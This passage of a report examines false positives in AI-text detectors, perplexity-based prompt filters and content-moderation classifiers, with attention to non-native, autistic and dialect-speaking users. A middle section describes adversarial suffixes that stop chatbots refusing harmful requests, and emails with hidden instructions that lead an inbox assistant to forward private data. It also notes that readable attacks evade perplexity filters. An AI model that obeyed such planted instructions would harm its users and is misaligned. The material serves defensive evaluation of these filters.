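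The same corrections to the manuscripts made Fast-DetectGPT flag more of them and MAGE flag fewer. The paper's two sets of figures differ in the size of these changes but not in their direction. Authorship and content had hardly changed, so both detectors were reacting to style.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found that light grammar correction raised a detector's estimated probability of AI authorship by 15 to 21 percentage points for non-native essays, about three times the effect on already fluent writing. ChatGPT's vocabulary edits and an editor's grammar corrections both bring a text closer to native English, but they can move its score in opposite directions. Knowing that a writer is non-native is therefore not enough to predict whether they will be flagged. A careful writer with correct grammar and a limited vocabulary is probably at greater risk than one who makes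 many mistakes.

### Why a trained detector can do better

The weakness of a plain perplexity score is easiest to see by comparing it with what a detector ought to measure. For a text $x$, the evidence that a machine wrote it is the *likelihood ratio*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}.$$

Perplexity roughly measures the top of this fraction and ignores the bottom. Suppose a stock phrase in a formal letter has a probability of 1 in 100 whether a person or a machine is writing. Its perplexity is low, but the fraction equals 1, so the phrase is not evidence either way. A rarer phrase might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 from a machine and 1 in 100,000 from a person. Its perplexity is higher, but the fraction equals 100, which is strong evidence of a machine.

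Smirnov found the expected pattern among detectors that need no training. Log-rank scored a random piece of formal human prose as more machine-like than a random informal piece 91% of the time. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's predictability with a suitable reference level, did so 45% and 33% of the time, so neither was biased against formal prose by this measure.

A classifier trained on both human and machine writing can learn the bottom of the fraction from the human examples, though it may still use perplexity. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained detectors on the perplexity of the whole essay and on the average, extremes and spread of its sentences' perplexities. Such a classifier can, for example, treat a mix of predictable and surprising sentences as a sign of human writing, even if the essay as a whole is fairly predictable.

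Hao works at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Exams suit detectors because the questions are fixed and the organisation has plenty of genuine answers from both native and non-native speakers. His ETS colleague Jiang describes detectors trained for the GRE that identified ChatGPT's essays with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers also compared how the detectors performed on native and non-native writers. Hao thinks a carefully built detector need not be biased against non-native writers. A company that checks text from any source cannot match its training data to its users so closely.

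Another technique, *hard-negative mining*, is to search for human texts that the current detector wrongly flags, add them to the training data and train again. The company Pangram says it has brought its detector's false-positive rate close to zero this way. The technique also worked on the Swahili chats, but the company has to find the neglected texts first.

### The case that training cannot remove the bias

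Smirnov argues that training helps much less than this suggests. In his experiments, the underlying language model already represented how typical a text is, and training the detector mostly amplified that signal. Whatever else the detector learned worked on text from the AI models in its training data but poorly on text from others. A detector that has to catch text from new AI models would then depend on typicality, which also makes it flag people who write in a polished, conventional way.

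His main detector flagged 34% of New York Times articles and 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students at its default threshold. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI text in familiar material, it flagged only 5.5% of those essays. But catching 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models meant flagging 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections. Several kinds of retraining either left the problem in place, shifted the false flags to other writers or ruined the detector's ability to catch AI text.

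Non-native essays fared much better, with two of his three detectors flagging no more than 13% of them at the same demanding threshold. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Liang and colleagues both make sense if predictable writing causes the false positives and a writer's group matters only because of how its members tend to write. The native speakers in Liang and colleagues' study were 13-year-olds, and a newspaper reporter probably writes more predictably than either they or the non-native writers do.

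Smirnov also compared 56 publicly available detectors and found that those best at recognising text from unfamiliar AI models tended to wrongly flag formal writing most often. None did well on both measures, but one missed the fairness cut-off by less than half a percentage point. The comparison also left out 20 detectors that did badly on both, which makes any trade-off look stronger. His proof that recalibration cannot solve the problem assumes that scores for human writing depend only on typicality. A company that retrains its detector on every major new AI model can rely less on typicality, so commercial detectors may have avoided the trade-off in practice.

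### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Independent tests suggest that the best detectors largely have, at least for published writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

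| Detector | False-positive rate, Jabarian and Imas | False-positive rate, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 4% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | not tested |

The first column uses a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, and the second uses each detector's own verdict. Despite their low rates, Pangram and GPTZero caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a simple prompt in Epoch AI's test. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies through a text, so perplexity can evidently be part of an accurate detector.

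A detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author contributed five passages. Error rates also differ between kinds of writing, which the averages don't show. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and it flagged one fiction passage in ten. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero made no errors on résumés but flagged 2.4% of product reviews, which averaged 80 words, using a threshold tuned to reviews.

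Results also varied widely in a test by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, some detectors cleared every human text while others failed on all of them. Pangram and Originality.ai were among the reliable ones, so Originality.ai's trouble with fiction may depend on the passages or the version. The Guild feared that writers who spend decades learning to write clearly and concisely end up writing like the AI models trained on such prose.

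These detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text. When Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter of the scientific ones. At the threshold that gave Originality.ai its low false-positive rate in the 2025 test, it missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4. A company can always reduce wrongful accusations by letting more AI text through, and a school that cares mainly about avoiding such accusations may welcome that.

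Neither test included student essays or compared groups of writers. Established authors and Victorian novelists are also not typical of the people who have to defend themselves against a detector's result. Much of their work is public, so the companies may have trained on it.

### Results for language learners

The most relevant new figures on students come from GPTZero, a company with an interest in the result. GPTZero (2026) reported that version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of Liang and colleagues' 91 TOEFL essays and none of 10,402 essays by American pupils, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by pupils with disabilities. If the false-positive rate for English learners were above about 0.3%, at least one of their essays would probably have been flagged.

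That is a large improvement on 2023, when an earlier GPTZero was one of the seven detectors. But the TOEFL essays have been public for three years, and GPTZero's engineers knew that people would test on them. The company kept the 10,402 essays out of training, but if it trained on the rest of the collection they came from, the detector had already been trained on essays of the same kind. The post also gives no detection rate for version 5.0.

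GPTZero's competitors report similarly small gaps between non-native and native writers. On texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin put its false-positive rate at 1.4% for non-native and 1.3% for native writers in 2023, and Pangram reported 0.02% and 0.00% in 2026. If these figures are right, false-positive rates differ far more between the companies than between native and non-native writers.

Independent researchers have found more bias in detectors that anyone can download. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 of these detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils, 10,664 of whom were learning English. Most of the detectors scored the learners' essays as more machine-like than the other pupils' essays. In four, the effect was statistically clear and large enough to matter.

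Those four were also poor detectors. On a separate test of accuracy, their AUROCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.81, and two did worse than guessing. The three detectors with AUROCs above 0.9 were also biased against English learners, but only slightly. In these results, the more accurate detectors seem to be fairer, perhaps because a detector that finds no real evidence of AI use relies on style alone.

The analysis could understate the problem, because Stowe and colleagues held perplexity and length constant. If detectors flag English learners because they write predictably, this adjustment removes part of the effect. But the unadjusted differences in average score were also small for the three accurate detectors. Among English learners, though, the detectors flagged non-White pupils' essays at a higher rate than White pupils' essays. Most systems flagged poorer pupils less often than richer ones,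 so social disadvantage in general does not explain the pattern.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) extended the comparison to dialect, age, political leaning and other categories, using over 200,000 samples and four open detectors. It reports lower recall (the detection rate) on texts from underrepresented groups. This means that the detectors miss more AI text written in those groups' styles. Whether members of those groups also face more false accusations depends on the false-positive rate.

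### Autistic writers

Many autistic people have reported that teachers or software mistook their writing for a machine's. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. After they also adjusted for other features, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

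Posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher, so perplexity doesn't explain this gap. Chambers and Kelley note that descriptions of autistic language emphasise both repetition and odd, original phrasing, which might cancel out in the average. The detector must have responded to something else, which they could not identify.

The study has serious limits. Forum membership is a rough sign of autism, the groups' topics differed, and some posts may really have been written by AI. If each group included both autistic and non-autistic people, a real gap would usually look smaller, according to the study, but different topics could create a gap where none exists.

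The choice of detector matters even more. RoBERTa detectors from the same 2019 family flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts and 95% of Jabarian and Imas's passages, which included blogs and reviews. The texts alone are unlikely to explain a jump from under 2% to over 90%. The teams may have used different versions or interpreted the output differently. GPTZero's result for pupils with disabilities is more encouraging, but it does not include separate figures for autistic pupils.

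### Accusations against students

Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, received a zero for an assignment after a detector, which she said was Turnitin's, flagged it. She is autistic and blamed the flag on her formulaic style. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* (October 2024) reported that her teacher eventually changed the grade but warned her that another flag would count as plagiarism. People can also suspect AI use without a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a case in which somebody accused an autistic professor of using AI to write emails.

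Such accusations seem to be fairly common. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Survey answers cannot show which accusations were false or how many began with a detector.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Its students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and the university calculated that even the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin advertised would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. OpenAI withdrew its detector the same year, and later held back another tool partly because it might harm people who write in a second language. Many other schools kept using detectors, and in a 2024 survey two thirds of American teachers said they used them regularly.

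Small differences in the false-positive rate matter when a detector checks many documents. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes a Turnitin figure of 0.51% per document and claims 0.004% for its own product. At a university with 100,000 honest papers a year, the first rate would produce about 500 wrong flags and the second would produce 4. Pangram is comparing its own measurement with a competitor's, so the true gap may differ.

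AI-written essays are also much more common than attacks on a computer network, so a detector with the same error rates would have a smaller share of false alarms among its flags. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of papers and a detector caught 90% of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.51%, about 95% of its flags would be correct. A teacher who saw that the detector was nearly always right might stop listening to students who deny the charge, even though one flag in twenty would be wrong. For a group with the 61% false-positive rate of the 2023 TOEFL essays, only 14% of flags would be correct.

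Replacing the detector with a teacher's judgment may not help. Stowe and colleagues recruited expert readers, who were right 45% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, though they showed no significant bias against any group. But practice seems to make a big difference. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made one error between them on 300 articles.

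A record of how a student wrote an essay is better evidence than the finished text. Hao describes systems that log keystrokes, pauses and revisions, since people usually hesitate and rewrite as they work, while a pasted essay appears all at once. But these systems still rely on an idea of normal writing, and a student who drafts by hand and then types up the result may produce the same log as one who copies from a chatbot.

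### Filters for surprising prompts

Some attacks on chatbots add a string of characters that an algorithm found by trial and error. The string makes no sense to people but can stop the model from refusing a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested filters that block such prompts because of their high perplexity.

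The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocks it above a threshold. Its weakness is that ordinary text around the odd string dilutes the average. A *windowed* filter divides the prompt into short stretches, or windows, and blocks it if any one of them is too surprising. With $k$ tokens in each window $w$ and a threshold $T$, it blocks the prompt if

$$\max_{w}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in w}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right) > T.$$

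Suppose a message of 100 tokens has 90 ordinary ones, with an average surprise ($-\ln p$) of 2, and ten very odd ones in a row, with an average of 9. The average for the whole message is 2.7, a perplexity of about 15, while the odd stretch alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. A windowed filter would easily flag that stretch, but it would do so even if the ten tokens were a harmless serial number.

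Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, using windows of ten tokens. They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from a standard chatbot test, using five models to compute the probabilities.

| Model that supplies the probabilities | Ordinary instructions blocked, whole-text filter | Ordinary instructions blocked, windowed filter |
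|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The models are old and small by today's standards, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. But every row used the same instructions, and whether a harmless one got through depended heavily on which model was used to measure how surprising it was. A company that replaces the model behind its filter therefore also changes who gets blocked.

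Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that the filters let through every harmful request in the collection, which was possible because the requests were in ordinary English. The filters still blocked about one harmless instruction in 12. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to catch the attack strings and leave harmful requests to the model's own training. But passing such a filter is not evidence of good intentions.

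If one prompt in 1,000 contained an attack string and the whole-text filter caught them all, only about 1.6% of its alarms would be real. Jain and colleagues concluded that no service could accept turning away so many honest users, and suggested using the filter to choose which prompts to check more closely. For example, a second model could rephrase each flagged prompt. Rephrasing usually keeps a prompt's meaning but destroys an attack string, so a false alarm would do the user little harm.

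Detectors of AI writing make more mistakes on short texts because they have less evidence, but a windowed filter is more likely to flag a long text by mistake, because it checks more windows. If each window of an ordinary document had a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and the windows were independent, the filter would flag about 1% of documents with ten windows and nearly 10% of those with a hundred.

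### Code, web addresses and other languages

Google DeepMind tried the same idea on emails. An assistant that reads a user's inbox may open a message with hidden instructions, such as to forward private information to the sender. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a filter with windows of 20 tokens caught 81% of one kind of gibberish attack without flagging any harmless email in the test, but did badly against attacks in readable language.

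The false-positive rate is low partly because the researchers chose the threshold to give a particular rate on a set of harmless emails. They warned that a single threshold may not suit every topic. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter tuned on everyday messages could produce many false positives on them, though the researchers did not measure how many. These errors would most affect programmers, scientists and anyone who sends a lot of links. A long web address with random characters, for example, is the kind of short, surprising stretch that a windowed filter is designed to catch.

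Languages with little text on the internet should have the same problem, since a model trained on few examples of a language predicts it poorly. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues reported false-positive rates by language. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that adding perplexity to a guard model raised the false-positive rate on Swahili chats from zero to about 11%. Those chats were machine translations and the monitor was not a pure perplexity filter, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how often a perplexity filter would wrongly flag Swahili speakers.

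### The same person at both ends

Both kinds of monitor could flag a Swahili speaker who studies in English, even though she has broken no rule. A prompt filter may find her Swahili question to a chatbot too surprising, and a crude text detector may find her essay in careful, simple English too predictable. If she asked the question in English and wrote the essay in a more unusual style, both monitors would be less likely to flag her, though she would be no more honest than before.

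People who do break the rules can make the same adjustments. Most of ChatGPT's essays passed the 2023 detectors after it rewrote them in literary language, and Smirnov got 86 of 100 previously detected AI texts past his detector by having the model choose less likely words. A harmful request in plain English passes a perplexity filter without any adjustment.

In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. A predictable essay is evidence of AI use only to the extent that AI produces such essays more often than honest students with the same background and assignment do. Likewise, a surprising string is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attackers produce such strings more often than people who write code or Swahili do. Perplexity under a single language model doesn't measure either ratio, because the model's predictions depend on the text it learned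 from and contain no information about how these particular people normally write.

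## Content moderation: harmless speech in minority dialects and communities

Detectors that rely on perplexity can misjudge a non-native writer's plain prose. Abuse classifiers on social platforms can also learn errors from the people who label their training posts. If annotators mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, the classifier learns to flag the greeting, however common it is.

### Annotators who did not know the dialect

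Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this error in tweets in African American English, a dialect that many but not all African Americans use. They examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. The builders of the first had gathered about 25,000 tweets, starting from 1,000 terms in a hate-speech database, and online workers had labelled them as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second contained about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none.

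A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on tweets in African American English with its errors on tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

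| Error | Collection | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "offensive" | 25,000 tweets | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labelled "abusive" | 100,000 tweets | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly labelled "none" | 25,000 tweets | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Wrongly labelled "none" | 100,000 tweets | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers made the harsh mistake more than five times as often on tweets in African American English as on tweets in white-aligned English, and the lenient mistake about seven times as often on the white-aligned tweets. The 46.3% includes errors on hate speech as well as on harmless tweets. About a quarter of the tweets not labelled "offensive" in that collection were hate speech, and calling one of those merely offensive also counted as an error.

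The first classifier was more accurate overall on tweets in African American English (about 94%) than on the others (88%). Its error rate could still be 46.3% on the African American English tweets labelled inoffensive only if annotators had called nearly nine in ten of the tweets in that dialect offensive, so that the classifier could score well by agreeing with them. The dialect was therefore not rare among the offensive examples. If some of those labels were wrong, the classifier's flags on the same tweets were counted as correct, so these figures may understate the problem.

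To test the annotators, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings for each. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, or instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of ratings that marked the tweet as something that could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were told to consider race. The tweets were the same, so the added information or instructions changed the ratings, though Sap and colleagues acknowledged that workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

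Three quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, but hiring more Black annotators might not have been enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, and that annotators' race made no difference to those ratings.

The problem extended beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets. All five tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. Both teams compared flag rates on unlabelled tweets, so they had to assume that neither dialect's tweets are more abusive on average.

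*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) presented an early remedy that changed the training method but not the labels. It used *adversarial training*, in which a second network is trained to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal activity, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction difficult. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little loss in performance. Performance here means agreement with the annotators, so some of that small loss could come from cases where the classifier was right and the annotators were wrong.

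### Rude friends and polite extremists

Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text seems. Sap and colleagues found that it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as equally harmless.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, applied Perspective to tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag performers often use *mock impoliteness*, playful insults that help LGBTQ people cope with hostility, while a white nationalist can argue for expelling a minority without swearing. Perspective may have measured rudeness quite well, but a platform that used its score to find hatred would have removed many harmless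 accounts.

### Newer moderators in eleven languages

These results are dated. The 2019 classifiers were small networks that learned mainly from the labelled tweets, whereas modern language models are trained on far more examples of how people use a word. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested whether newer systems do better in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They ran public test posts in eleven languages through a keyword list, an older kind of toxicity classifier and three language models trained as moderators.

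Native speakers had written or checked the posts. Some were harmless but looked like hate, such as replies that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. In English these included reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a community has adopted for itself. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. Other posts were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows the results for the two larger language models in five of the languages.

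| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The models could barely distinguish harmless posts from hateful ones in Hindi, with an AUROC of 0.54. Qwen3Guard left most posts of both kinds unflagged. Both models had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, so an auditor who looked only at those rates would wrongly conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. The keyword list contained Hindi words only in their native script, so it flagged no Hindi posts, harmless or hateful.

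Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Excluding Hindi, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rates ranged from 23% to 31% across ten languages. Most of those languages had about 400 harmless posts, so chance alone would produce a spread of six or seven points. The differences in missed hate are far too large to be due to chance.

More capable models did better in some languages but not in others. The average AUROC in nine languages rose from 0.65 for the smallest language model to 0.81 for the two larger ones. In Hindi it did not rise, and in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, although PolyGuard's training had included both languages. Individual native speakers scored much higher on a comparable measure, with 0.92 in Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic.

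Reclaimed slurs also remained difficult. The smallest language model wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless examples. Four systems from 2021, including two commercial ones, had wrongly flagged between 60% and 82%, yet they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Training data probably contains many examples of harmless swearing, because ordinary users swear often, but few of slurs used with affection.

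These rates are much higher than a platform would see on everyday posts, because the harmless test posts resemble hate by design. The language models were also built to check requests to chatbots. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that sells moderation. The study did not test African American English, so it cannot show whether the gap that Sap and colleagues found has closed. Some of its labels are also disputable, since French annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless French posts hateful.

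Sabadin and colleagues warn against correcting only false positives. Raising the threshold for flagging posts in a dialect would spare its speakers some wrongful flags, but would also leave up more of the abuse they receive in that dialect.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

On a platform, a classifier's errors combine with errors in rules, staffing and penalties. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

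Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. It more often left up posts that broke its rules when they were in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of the difference to Meta's moderation tools. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks. Its automated systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, partly because its rules reflected US law on terrorist organisations.

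BSR suggested two further causes for Meta to investigate. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on the Palestinian dialect, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand it. On peak days, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

A contractor's employee mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa after copying terms from a US Treasury document that named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Palestinians were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and the block removed their posts from the hashtag's search results.

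Each wrongful removal also added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts down other people's feeds. Meta did not tell users when it reduced the visibility of their posts. It lifted the strike if a user appealed successfully, but wrong strikes stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed.

The review contains no false-positive rates. BSR wrote that nobody knew how much violating content there was in Israel and Palestine, so there was no standard for how much Meta should have removed. Meta also removed harmless posts and left up violating ones in both Arabic and Hebrew. For example, it removed harmless posts by Israelis and left up praise of Hamas. But the finding about tools does not depend on exact rates, because a classifier that exists in only one language can make errors only in that language.

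In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) said it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. It dropped a proposal to track how much hate targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because it had other priorities. Without such figures, it is hard to tell which groups Meta's systems fail to protect.

### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to the number of wrongful removals. In December 2024 the company removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large-scale spam.

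Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and switched off some error-prone ones while it worked on them. In some cases it required several layers of review before removing content. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on users' reports for less serious ones.

Meta had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the weekly reduction at more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026.

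A 75% cut in mistakes can be consistent with a precision of 91%, which is only slightly above the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the two measures may not cover the same actions or countries. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then raises its threshold so that it removes 400, 36 of them wrongly. Its mistakes fall by 76%, while its precision rises only from 85% to 91%.

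Of the 600 posts that the platform no longer removes, 486 break its rules, so a higher threshold also leaves more harmful content up. At Meta, the increase looked small at first. The share of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent and graphic content to its work on reducing mistakes. By mid-2026 that share had reached 0.20–0.21%, but Meta had changed its training for the reviewers who label samples and also blamed world events, so thresholds may explain little of the later rise.

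Critics doubt that these figures capture the harm. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, objected that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, even if the person it targets would consider it one. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group and Meta may be counting different things.

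Meta's precision figures also give little information about minority dialects. To calculate them, reviewers label a sample of removed content, and a third person decides if two disagree. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the sample covers multiple languages, but the company publishes a single global figure for each platform. If reviewers make the same mistakes with a dialect as the classifiers, they will count wrongful removals as correct.

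*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These reports would reveal a gap in accuracy between German and Polish. But the requirement does not cover Arabic, which is not an official EU language, and dialects of English are included in the English average, not reported separately.

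Precision also differs from the false-positive rate. Meta's closest figure to the false-positive rate is the share of all content that it wrongly removes, which was below 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. Because people post hundreds of billions of posts and comments in a quarter, even a much smaller share would mean many millions of mistakes. Later in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

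Meta is now moving moderation to more advanced language models, which it says make fewer mistakes in tests, but reports of wrongful bans have continued. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal only to more AI. Dobler (2026) described Meta employees' complaints about the errors in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor*.

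### What successful appeals measure

The DSA gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* used the platforms' filings to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, and called such a rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

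But people choose whether to appeal, and those who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to. Let $w$ be the share of removals that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrongful removals that users appeal, and $a_c$ the share of correct removals that they appeal. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, then

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{w\,a_w}{w\,a_w + (1-w)\,a_c}.$$

This equals $w$ only if users appeal both kinds of removal equally often. The following invented example compares two groups of users.

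| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 |
| Wrongful removals appealed | 30 | 12 |
| Correct removals appealed | 45 | 32 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 27% |

Group B has twice as many wrongful removals but a lower reversal rate, because its members rarely appeal. They may not know the language of the appeal form, or they may expect to lose. Many Palestinians told BSR that they felt helpless to change what Meta did.

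Even in group A, where the reversal rate is 40%, only 10% of removals were wrong. The false-positive rate also depends on the harmless posts that the platform left up, which appeal data don't include. If group A wrote a million harmless posts, its false-positive rate would be 0.01%.

The large differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it resolved, while the online shop SHEIN did so in 93.5%. YouTube might make fewer mistakes, receive more unfounded complaints or review complaints less generously. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the same half-year, which suggests that such complaints at least partly explain the gap.

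Users who lose can go to an independent body, and 85.5% of these bodies' decisions went against the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that this figure is so high because platforms often don't supply the disputed content. The centre, which is one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Users won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those where the centre could review the content.

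Most of the reviewed cases were also about misses, with users complaining that a platform had left harmful content up. In the nearly 600 cases about removed posts, the centre overturned 52% of decisions. It overturned 35% in the cases about suspended accounts, where a wrong flag does the most damage. However, it received enough material to review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes.

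### When a miss could cost lives

Meta kept its automated searches for the most severe violations when it relaxed the rest. This is easy to justify, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed post on appeal but can't undo a killing. If leaving up a real call to violence is 50 times as bad as removing a harmless post, a platform should remove any post with more than about a 2% chance of being a real one, even though most posts near that threshold are harmless. Minorities can also be harmed when platforms leave real calls to violence up. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which found that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

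Critics can accept this reasoning and still dispute the numbers used in it. A wrongful removal does more harm during a conflict, when people rely on posts to document events and find safety. A platform may also rank violations in an order that doesn't match their danger. In 2021 Meta punished violations of its rules on dangerous organisations, such as praise for a banned group, more heavily than incitement to violence. BSR found that the false strikes did more harm because so many were issued under those rules.

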